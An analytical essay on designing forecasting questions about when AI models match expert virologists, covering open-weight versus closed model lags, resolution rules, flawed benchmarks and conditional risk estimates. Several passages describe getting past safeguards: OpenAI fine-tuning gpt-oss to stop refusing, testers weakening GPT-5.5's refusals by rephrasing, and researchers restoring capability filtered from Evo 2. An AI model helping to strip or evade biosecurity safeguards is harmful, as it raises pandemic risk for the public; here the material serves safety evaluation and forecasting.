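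Ho and Berg point out that developers may have an incentive to test too little or under-report what they find, because a worrying result brings extra safety work. Outside testing helps with this, but an outsider can underestimate a model by using unsuitable settings, as OpenAI says happened on ARC-AGI-3. SecureBio found a reasonable compromise by accepting OpenAI's suggestions for getting the best performance from GPT-5.6 Sol while keeping control of its own methods.

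Outside testers may not control what they publish, either. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement and says that OpenAI's review led to no changes in its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. A forecasting question that relies on such a report could lose its source when the result is most important.

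## Deciding whether closed and open-weight models both count

Two models with the same VCT score can carry very different risks if people can download one but can use the other only through its developer. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weaknesses in its safeguards, and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that developers permanently lose these options once they publish a model's parameters. Anyone can then keep a copy on a private system, share it or train it further, and further training can weaken or remove the model's refusals.

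AISI also sees benefits in openness. People can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change. Some AI safety research needs access to the parameters. A question writer can see a reason to count the two kinds of model separately without deciding whether developers should publish parameters.

### Asking for two dates

"When will an AI system match expert virologists?" will usually resolve when a closed model reaches that level, because the most capable models have usually been closed. Asking only about open-weight models would delay the answer and give less warning. It is better to ask for two dates, one for the first model of any kind and one for the first open-weight model. This also helps show whether forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving or about how soon someone will release an equally capable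 open-weight model.

The second date needs its own rules. Epoch AI distinguishes parameters that anyone may use freely from those with a licence that restricts use or forbids commercial use. Both kinds should count, because someone planning an attack won't care about the licence. The developer's name is not a reliable guide to whether a model's parameters are public. Alibaba, for instance, publishes the parameters of some Qwen models and keeps others closed.

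Developers can also release a model in stages. According to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters on 27 July. Only the later date should count for an open-weight milestone. The rules should also cover parameters that someone steals and publishes, and open-weight models that pass only after an outsider trains them further. For models trained further, the rules should specify whether the milestone is dated from the model's release or the outsider's result.

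### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

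The word "significantly" affects the estimated lag. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, while the closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But the uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it might be as good as Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI's rule decides close cases in favor of open-weight models. If Epoch AI had required a strictly higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

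The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. This also suggests that four months is a low estimate. Epoch AI gives two more reasons the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warns that testers who rely on outside companies to run open-weight models may get a degraded version, which would exaggerate the gap.

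Estimates for particular abilities range from four to seven months. The table includes results from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)'s *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and from *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's research.

| Ability | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
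| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| A long simulated cyberattack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best at the time | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | Several | Best at the time | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

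AISI says its cyber results don't support inferences about other abilities. The lag can differ between them. CAISI also found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, four months behind on cyber tasks, but it found the model six months behind overall. AISI doesn't offer its range as a prediction, either. It had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, and it doesn't know whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

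A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* describes a joint test by AISI and CAISI in July 2026. Kimi K3 scored about 32% on exploiting software vulnerabilities, a record for an open-weight model, while the leading American models averaged 76%.

### OpenAI's test of the worst case

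Testing an open-weight model as released shows little about what other people could turn it into. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make it as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version that did not refuse requests, then trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

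On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. On SecureBio's four tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 with browsing. When the version OpenAI planned to release was tested without browsing, an open-weight rival scored at or near its level on most of OpenAI's tests. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High threshold.

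Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so they probably overstated how much its release would add to what attackers could already get from other open-weight models, which is an error on the side of caution. But they may also have understated what gpt-oss itself could do, because their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and a real attacker might restore some of the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it was deciding whether to release the model, although SecureBio took part in some of the tests.

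Measuring only what each release adds can hide a large total increase, and better testing can't fix this. If every new open-weight model scores two points higher than the last, each release looks harmless, but ten of them add 20 points. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend looking at absolute risk as well. An open-weight milestone reflects absolute risk because it marks a fixed level of ability, however small the final step to reach it was.

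### A rough lag for biology

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and gpt-oss on 5 August. If the modified gpt-oss matched o3, the biology lag was just under four months. This is close to Epoch AI's general estimate, but it rests on one pair of models from a single company, and that company could use its own training methods to improve the open one. On OpenAI's own biology tests, gpt-oss did not match o3, so those tests would give a longer lag.

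Three of SecureBio's four tests are text-only, but about two-thirds of the questions in the fourth, the VCT, include an image. Because gpt-oss can't read images, its VCT result presumably covers only the text questions. A text-only score can't resolve a forecasting question about the whole test. An open-weight model might also take longer to pass the full version if Epoch AI's seven-month lag on photographs applies here.

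With those reservations, the result matters for the 2025 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute credits o3 with matching the top team of virologists. If gpt-oss equalled o3 on the VCT as well as on average, an open-weight model reached the same level by August 2025, more than four years before the median respondent expected any model to do so. An open-weight model probably matched the average specialist even earlier, because R1-0528, released in May 2025, was only a few points behind o3 on average, and o3's VCT score was about twice the experts'.

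More recent scores don't allow a better estimate:

- All 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested in 2026 beat the expert average on SecureBio's pathogen test, but the results don't show when an open-weight model first did so.
- CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biological questions, but only to see whether it answered and in how much detail. It did not check whether the answers were right.
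- On a biology test by the evaluation company Vals AI, Kimi K3 had 74 incorrect attempts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 87, GPT-5.6 Sol 78 and GPT-6 Astra 56. Kimi K3 seems to have done slightly better than Sol, but Vals AI counts refusals as incorrect, so the ranking may partly reflect caution.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the closed models' lead at around four months without explaining the figure. Epoch AI's general estimate is the same, so the figure may not be separate evidence about biology. SecureBio's public dashboard of test scores is a better source for future questions. It includes a Bio Capabilities Index, calculated with the same method as Epoch AI's general index, and SecureBio runs its tests under identical configurations. A forecaster could measure the lead directly by comparing when closed and open-weight models reach the same value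 on the index.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Developers can also try to keep an open-weight model from learning hazardous biology, so that removing its refusals reveals less. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

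So the halving seems to have had little effect. This evidence is indirect because the two models differ in other ways. Halving is also a much weaker measure than removal, since a model may still learn a fact that appears in half as many documents. The finding is therefore compatible with what *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) more hopefully claims, that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight language models.

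Experience is less encouraging with specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes people, other animals and plants) out of its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model on the kind of data its developers had excluded. GovAI concludes that filtering slows down or deters attackers but doesn't block them when the model is open-weight and the data are public. Boyi Wei and colleagues (2025) proposed BioRiskEval, a framework for testing how robust such protections are.

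A language model with web access can also look up information that was filtered out of its training data. Wallace and colleagues say that browsing substantially improves scores on biological-risk tests. Filtering is probably more effective against an unskilled attacker who uses the model alone than against someone with expertise and good tools. It also gives forecasters a reason not to apply a general estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models to biology, since a filtered open-weight model could match a closed model in mathematics and programming but stay well behind it in virology.

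### Which date matters more for risk

SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if highly capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. Its BioTIER test measures whether models refuse hazardous biological requests and still answer harmless ones. Among 52 models, the most cautious refused almost all the hazardous requests, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Reflection AI later reported a refusal rate of 64.6% for its Beam model, but a refusal rate is less reassuring if users can retrain the model.

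There is also a case that the closed date matters more. Closed models are stronger, so a person who gets past their safeguards gets better advice than any open-weight model could give, and thieves could copy a closed model's parameters before a comparable open-weight model existed. The safeguards are also uneven. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, its experts could sometimes weaken the model's refusals by rephrasing a request. Developers' control over closed models doesn't always make them safer, either. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose by almost 30%, but those of GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell.

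Much of this disagreement depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work. If they stop nine in ten of the people who try to misuse a model, an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would help ten times as many of those people. If they stop only two in ten, the open-weight model would help just 1.25 times as many, and most of the danger would already have been present when the closed model was released. The actual share stopped is unknown, and it surely differs between novices and experts.

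Openness can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke in in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because attackers can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. His objection is probably stronger in biology, where a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

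Publishing a model's parameters doesn't mean everyone can run it. *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. Most people would have to use it through a company that runs it, and that company could monitor them. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier models within a year or less, so this obstacle may not last long.

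Which of the two dates has passed therefore matters a great deal for a forecast of risk in the next few months, but less over longer periods. The 2025 survey asked respondents to imagine AI matching the virologists by the end of March 2026 and to estimate the risk in 2028. If an open-weight model followed four to seven months later, it would have been available for at least 14 months before 2028 began. Respondents' estimates should already have allowed for an open-weight model of the same ability, except on the question in which advanced models had to stay closed.

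## Writing the question and deciding how it resolves

After a question writer chooses the test, the virologists, the models and the testing conditions, someone else must be able to apply those choices years later. By then, the test may have changed, or nobody may have run it for months. The wording "When will AI match expert virologists?" provides almost no guidance for resolving the question.

### From one line to a full set of rules

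A question about whether AI will "match" experts needs to name a test and a human baseline from the same version of that test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compares models on ProtocolQA with a human baseline of 79%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9%. Someone who used the 54% consensus baseline from OpenAI's written-answer version would wrongly conclude that the model had beaten experts by 23 points.

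A full version of the virology question might read:

> On what date will SecureBio, or another tester independent of the model's developer, first publish a result in which an AI model equals or outscores at least 90% of the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test?

It would come with these rules:

- Test: the 322-question version from April 2025, including images, under the strict multiple-choice rule.
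- Human baseline: the virologists whom SecureBio tested on that version. The tester compares the model with each of them on the questions that person answered.
- Eligible models: any general-purpose model, released or not. A separate question, otherwise identical, counts only open-weight models.
- Conditions: the average of at least ten runs, with one answer per question in each, from a version without refusals where one exists. Models trained on the test's questions don't count.
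- Source and date: the day the independent tester publishes the result. A developer's own score doesn't count.
- Deadline: 31 December 2030, after which the answer is "later than 2030".
- Ties and error: a tie with a virologist counts in the model's favour. The average decides, with no further margin.
- Corrections: a corrected answer key applies only if SecureBio re-marks the virologists as well as the model.
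- No result: suppose the question is still open at the deadline, and no independent tester has published a VCT score during 2030 for any of the five highest models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The question then resolves N/A (not applicable).
- Disputes: three people, named before the question opens, decide by majority.

Requiring ten runs makes the question less likely to resolve by luck. The question resolves the first time any model reaches the threshold, so if many models are close to it and each is run only once, a single lucky run could be enough. Suppose ten models would each average one point below a raw-score threshold, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. If each model gets one run, there is an 82% chance that at least one reaches the threshold. If the tester averages ten runs for each model, the chance is below 1%. Justen also used ten runs, so the requirement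 isn't unusual.

A stricter writer could require a model's whole 95% confidence interval to be above the threshold, but would have to specify which interval. The 0.3-point margin on GPT-5.5's VCT average of 52.0% reflects only how much its score varied between runs. If we treat the 322 questions as a sample of all the questions SecureBio could have written, the margin is about 5.5 points. GPT-5.5 would pass a 50% threshold only with the first margin. The plain average is easier to apply, and forecasters can allow for the uncertainty themselves.

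### When each version would have resolved

The table applies the draft and several variants to results from 2024 to 2026. Unless otherwise noted, each date is when the result became public. Some dates are approximate because an earlier model may have qualified.

| Variant | First known result that qualifies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The draft as written | o3, ahead of 94% of specialists | April 2025 |
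| The median specialist instead of 90% | SecureBio's first published results | April 2025 |
| The median specialist, dated by the model's release | Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 |
| 95% of specialists | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ahead of all of them | April 2026 or earlier |
| The best of five teams, as in the 2025 survey | o3 | July 2025 |
| A score of 50%, in any answer format, from any source | o3, 59% in OpenAI's easier format | April 2025 |
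| A score of 50%, in the strict format, from an independent tester | GPT-5.5, 52.0% | Around April 2026 |
| A score of 60%, from any source | Grok 4.1 Thinking, 61% | November 2025 |
| A score of 60%, from an independent tester | None known (GPT-6 Astra reached 57.8%) | Still open in October 2026 |

The first row is based on the assumption that SecureBio ran o3 often enough to satisfy the conditions. Justen's ten runs of o3 wouldn't have qualified, because he used only the text questions.

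The variants for the median specialist and for 90% of specialists resolve in the same month, although models reached those levels 14 months apart. SecureBio hadn't published anything before April 2025, so everything models had already achieved became public at once. A forecaster who expects steady progress could be badly wrong about a question like this just because the test is new.

The answer format and the source of the figures matter as much as the level of skill. Changing only the format and source moves the date of the 50% milestone by about a year. A question about the 60% milestone resolved in 2025 if it accepts developers' own figures; otherwise it remains open.

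### Questions that forecasters have published

Public platforms seem to have no question that resolves based on a VCT score. Most of their questions about AI and biological weapons resolve based on a statement by a developer or an official body.

Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) asked whether OpenAI would report a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks) by the end of 2025. The community forecast, from nine forecasters, was 40%. The AI Digest asked 421 people about the same outcome in its survey about 2025, and their median forecast was 30%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the question resolved yes. A model could qualify either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by meaningfully helping someone with basic training to create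 a threat. Many forecasters argued that the first was too hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but meeting the second was enough for the question to resolve yes.

OpenAI's wording makes this result less clear than it looks. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, OpenAI said when it released GPT-5 that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A forecast on the same question was still only 65% at that point. The survey also had a question about OpenAI's risk level for persuasion, which ended without an answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

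Anthropic's caution caused more trouble on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required the company to assert "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" that a model had reached its third AI Safety Level. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for that level. But Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that its policy lets it apply a higher standard before it is sure a model needs one, and that it was still evaluating the model. Traders therefore had no unhedged statement to go on, and the market later stood at 37%.

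Thresholds can also disappear while a question is open. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) concerns the company's CBRN level 4 and stays open until 2036, but Anthropic now uses different thresholds. FutureSearch's *Anthropic ASL-4 determination by May 2027* allows for such changes by accepting a formal statement that a model has crossed any of several next-tier thresholds, or that Anthropic has activated equivalent safeguards. A statement about the company as a whole that names no model doesn't count. These rules let the question resolve even if the thresholds change, but it can also resolve because a model crossed a threshold for cyberattacks or automated AI research, which would provide no information about biology.

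Other Manifold questions are about what people can do with AI's help:

- *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* has a sensible fallback, because it resolves N/A if no suitable new study appears. But it resolves yes if a study finds "far easier access" to pandemic agents and no if it finds little change, so a moderate effect fits neither answer.
- *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* names the bodies whose statements count. They include the British and American AI safety institutes, neither of which still has the name used in the question.
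- *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* counts internal tests of unreleased models. A commenter doubted that a developer would announce such a result, and expected something vague about a "concerning" capacity to help.

Few people forecast on any of these, so the probabilities deserve little weight. Traders on *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* gave a 50% chance that it would happen before the first half of 2028 and a 48% chance before the second half. These can't both be right, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* include a more precise biological milestone, whether scientists will assemble a fully synthetic ribosome (the structure that makes proteins in cells) by 2030, but they could do this without AI.

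### When results are missing or come from the developer

The owner of a private test decides when to run it and on which models. This affected the AI Digest survey's question on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering on which 1 represents the score of human experts. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. That result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

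If a question resolves "no" when there is no qualifying score, forecasters have to predict the tester's budget and schedule as well as AI progress. The draft's N/A rule is meant to prevent this, so that a "later than 2030" answer means someone tested leading models and they fell short. Another Manifold question, *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, resolves N/A after six months if Anthropic adopts a policy that prevents it from disclosing the result.

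A resolver who can't find an official result may turn to a website that collects scores. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* lists only one model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, at 61%. xAI reported that score itself, and the site has no verified results. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% and is marked as not updated for four months. A question about a 50% threshold would therefore resolve differently depending on which site the resolver used.

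An independent result is a better basis for the main question than a developer's score, which can be accurate but misleading, as OpenAI's 59% for o3 was. Still, developers' scores often appear first, and some come from model versions without refusals. A writer who wants an early warning can add a second question that accepts them.

Scores can also change after a question seems settled. Epoch AI first reported the best 2025 result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%. Both were above the median forecast of 60%, but a question with a 70% threshold would have switched from no to yes. The draft excludes results published after the deadline, but a resolver could still overlook one published before it. Waiting a month or two before resolving the question would make that less likely.

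### When the test itself is wrong

Even a respected test can contain many errors, as happened with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that this version addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

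In Tier 4, the 50 hardest problems, 12 were corrected and 7 were removed. In the worst case, all 19 errors made a right answer count as wrong, and a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original Tier 4. A forecasting question with a 70% threshold could then never have resolved yes, however good AI became.

backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly similar. Questions about which model leads would therefore mostly have resolved the same way, but a question about a fixed score could have resolved yes overnight without any model improving. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the new version as showing "a significant increase in AI math capabilities", which is easy to misread as news about the models alone.

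A question writer can resolve the question on the original version of a test or on the corrected one. Using the original keeps the question that forecasters answered, and Epoch AI still makes its first version available, but testers have little reason to keep paying to run a test they know is faulty. The corrected version measures ability better, which is what the forecasters were trying to predict. For the VCT, a comparison with people makes switching easier. If SecureBio changes a disputed answer, it can re-mark the virologists' old answers along with the model's, so "ahead of 90% of virologists" keeps roughly the same meaning, while a raw threshold of 50% does not.

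The question should also say what happens if scores are under review at the deadline. Anyone resolving a FrontierMath question with a deadline of 31 May would have had only old scores that Epoch AI already distrusted. If the test's owner has announced a review before the deadline, the platform should wait, perhaps for up to six months, for corrected scores from tests already run.

Errors in a test can push scores up or down. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI had engineers check in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions for using a different function name from the original programmer's. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the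 original solutions or problem descriptions, so the models had probably seen that material in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

The audit came too late to inform the AI Digest survey, where the median forecast for the test was 88% and the result was 80.9%. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed. A model that solved all the others and none of those would score just under 84%, so the median forecaster may have overestimated the test's ceiling more than AI's progress. Epoch AI doubted that errors had capped the scores, partly because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. But some of those solutions could have come from leaked answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the software's release notes that were missing from the problem description.

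OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Even by the lower count, only about 73% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. This was possible partly because some tests accepted incomplete solutions.

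A rule such as "if the test is withdrawn, use its recommended successor" would therefore have moved a forecasting question from one faulty test to another. It is safer to resolve the question N/A unless the dispute panel agrees that a successor measures the same thing at the same level. The rule also needs an observable trigger. Others could still run SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI stopped reporting it, so a question should depend on whether a qualifying tester still publishes results, not on whether a prominent company has lost confidence in the test.

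### Precautions before the question opens

The easiest precaution is to run the best available model before opening the question. The 2025 virology survey showed that a milestone can be much closer than respondents know. The AI Digest survey had a milder version of this problem. Soon after it opened, o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers updated their reference figures several weeks later, but some respondents had already reasoned from the old ones. Testing a leading model today would show that the draft question has already been answered.

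Asking about several rising thresholds reduces this risk. A writer starting in October 2026 could ask separately when an independent tester will report scores of 65%, 75% and 85% on the VCT, after first asking SecureBio whether the test's answer key is reliable enough for the 85% threshold. If a model reaches one threshold within weeks, the questions about the others still provide information. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer very informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are theorised to matter for real-world risk. Another option, then, is to fix a set of difficult tasks in advance and ask only about the score on those.

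Some benchmark items should stay secret, and the question should specify that the deciding score comes from items no developer has seen. SWE-bench took its problems from public software projects, which made leaks hard to avoid. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. In biology, secrecy is also a safety measure. Williams reports that the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament moved some questions about engineered pathogens to a separate survey because they worried about spreading hazardous information.

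Even careful rules leave disputes, and the person who wrote the question may have their own forecast at stake. A named panel is fairer if it decides only whether a published result satisfies the rules, not whether AI has "really" matched virologists. A question that resolves by expert opinion is different, because forecasters have to predict what the experts will think. The two kinds are easy to confuse. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its account of a three-year panel of AI experts, after publication because it had misdescribed a question that resolves by expert opinion.

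## Estimating how much a milestone should change the risk forecast

When AI passes a milestone, a forecaster has to decide how much to raise their estimate of the risk of an epidemic. Respondents to the 2025 survey did this in advance by giving conditional forecasts. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. Probability theory limits which combinations of such forecasts one person can hold without contradiction, so we can check whether these numbers are consistent.

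### What the two medians would mean for one person

Let E stand for an epidemic in 2028 and M for AI matching the virologists in early 2026. P(E | M) means the probability of E if M has happened. The rule of total probability is:

P(E) = P(M) × P(E | M) + P(not M) × P(E | not M)

The overall risk is an average of the risk with the milestone and the risk without it, weighted by how likely each case is.

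Suppose one person gave both of the survey's medians. The second half of the sum can't be negative, so P(M) × 1.5% is at most 0.3%, and P(M) is at most 20%. Below that limit, each value of P(M) determines the risk without the milestone. If P(M) is 5%, for example, that risk is (0.3% − 0.05 × 1.5%) ÷ 0.95, or about 0.24%.

| Chance of the milestone | Risk without it | Chance that AI had passed the milestone, if an epidemic happens |
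|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.24% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.17% | 50% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% |

Someone who gave the milestone a 20% chance would have to believe that people could cause an epidemic only if AI had matched the virologists. That is hard to defend, since a laboratory accident could cause one without any AI. Someone who put the risk without the milestone at 0.2% or more could give the milestone at most about an 8% chance. This fits the dates in the survey, since a person who expected the milestone after 2030 could reasonably have given it a chance of a few per cent by early 2026.

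### Why the medians of a group can break the rule

The 20% limit applies to one person's beliefs and not to a group's medians, which may come from different people. Here are three imaginary respondents, each of whom obeys the rule:

| Respondent | Chance of the milestone | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| B | 30% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
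| C | 5% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Median | 25% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The group's median risk estimates are the same as the survey's, but its median chance of the milestone is 25%, which would be inconsistent with those two risk estimates if one person gave all three. Putting the medians into the rule gives an overall risk of about 0.5% instead of 0.3%.

The example also shows how the word "fivefold" can mislead. The median risk with the milestone is five times the median overall risk, but the median respondent expects the risk only to double. A's estimate doubles, B's slightly less than doubles, and C's rises tenfold. The real respondents may have been more uniform. Checking this would require the median of each person's own ratio, which the survey's published summaries don't report.

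### What the baseline assumed

The derivation treats 0.3% as the overall risk, allowing for the possibility that AI passes the milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute supports this reading in the caption to its chart of the influenza scenarios, which describes the baseline as the risk "unconditionally". Elsewhere it calls the figure only a baseline, which some respondents may have understood as the risk if AI stayed roughly as it was.

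On that second reading, 0.3% is the risk without the milestone, and the 20% limit no longer applies. The overall risk would be 0.36% if the milestone had a 5% chance, and 0.9% if it had a 50% chance. The two readings therefore differ little while the milestone seems unlikely, but the difference grows as it becomes more likely. Anyone who repeats the survey should say which risk they mean.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

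If AI matched the virologists by early 2026, it would probably be progressing faster in general too, so by 2028 it might also be better at planning, using software tools and designing proteins. A sensible forecaster would therefore raise the risk estimate after the milestone even if troubleshooting advice were useless to an attacker.

A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case the risk of an epidemic is 2.1%, and a 90% chance that it is slow, in which case the risk is 0.1%. The overall risk is then 0.3%. Suppose also that AI has a 45% chance of matching the virologists in time if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow, and that its skill at troubleshooting has no effect on the risk. If AI matches them, the chance that progress is fast rises from 10% to 50%, and the overall risk rises from 0.3% to 1.1%.

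A government that responded by making every model refuse virology questions would still face a 1.1% risk. Someone who already knew that progress was fast would learn nothing about the risk from the milestone. The survey's 1.5% probably reflects both a real effect of better advice and evidence about the pace of AI, but the two medians don't show how much each contributes. Righetti similarly suggests that crossing one of his own thresholds might be a warning sign that later systems will be able to design even more catastrophic pathogens.

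The conditional estimate also reflects how respondents expected people to react to the milestone. If they expected developers to strengthen their safeguards, 1.5% is lower than the risk they would have estimated without that reaction.

A milestone may arrive early because AI improved faster than expected or because the test was easier than expected. If the team of virologists did worse than respondents had guessed, the milestone would arrive sooner without AI being any more dangerous. The more a forecaster attributes o3's result to an easier test, the less it should raise the risk estimate.

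### Whether risk estimates rose after AI passed the milestone

If respondents meant their conditional forecasts literally and learned nothing else important, their estimates should have risen from 0.3% to about 1.5% once they accepted o3's result. They might have risen slightly further, because o3 matched the virologists about a year earlier than *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* had asked respondents to assume, which left more time for misuse and further progress before 2028.

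As of October 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published its planned resurvey of the original respondents. The nearest substitute is the survey by Parry and colleagues, which polled 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3's result was public. Their median forecast was again 0.3%, and at least three-quarters of them gave 1% or less, below the 1.5% that the median expert in the original survey had forecast if the milestone were reached.

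The later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimates, so the lack of a rise is more surprising. The question explicitly included laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. AI coaching for novices might have little effect on the risk of accidents at professional laboratories, but both surveys asked about human-caused events, so this doesn't obviously explain the gap.

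The differences between the groups are harder to assess. The first 0.3% is the median among experts alone, while the second comes from a group in which two-fifths were superforecasters. Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in the earlier survey, so the mixture is probably not the whole explanation. But people disagree about this risk by factors of hundreds, and a new group could easily have started from a lower baseline. If its median would have been 0.1% before o3's result, then 0.3% would be a threefold rise. Nobody asked this group earlier, so its baseline is unknown.

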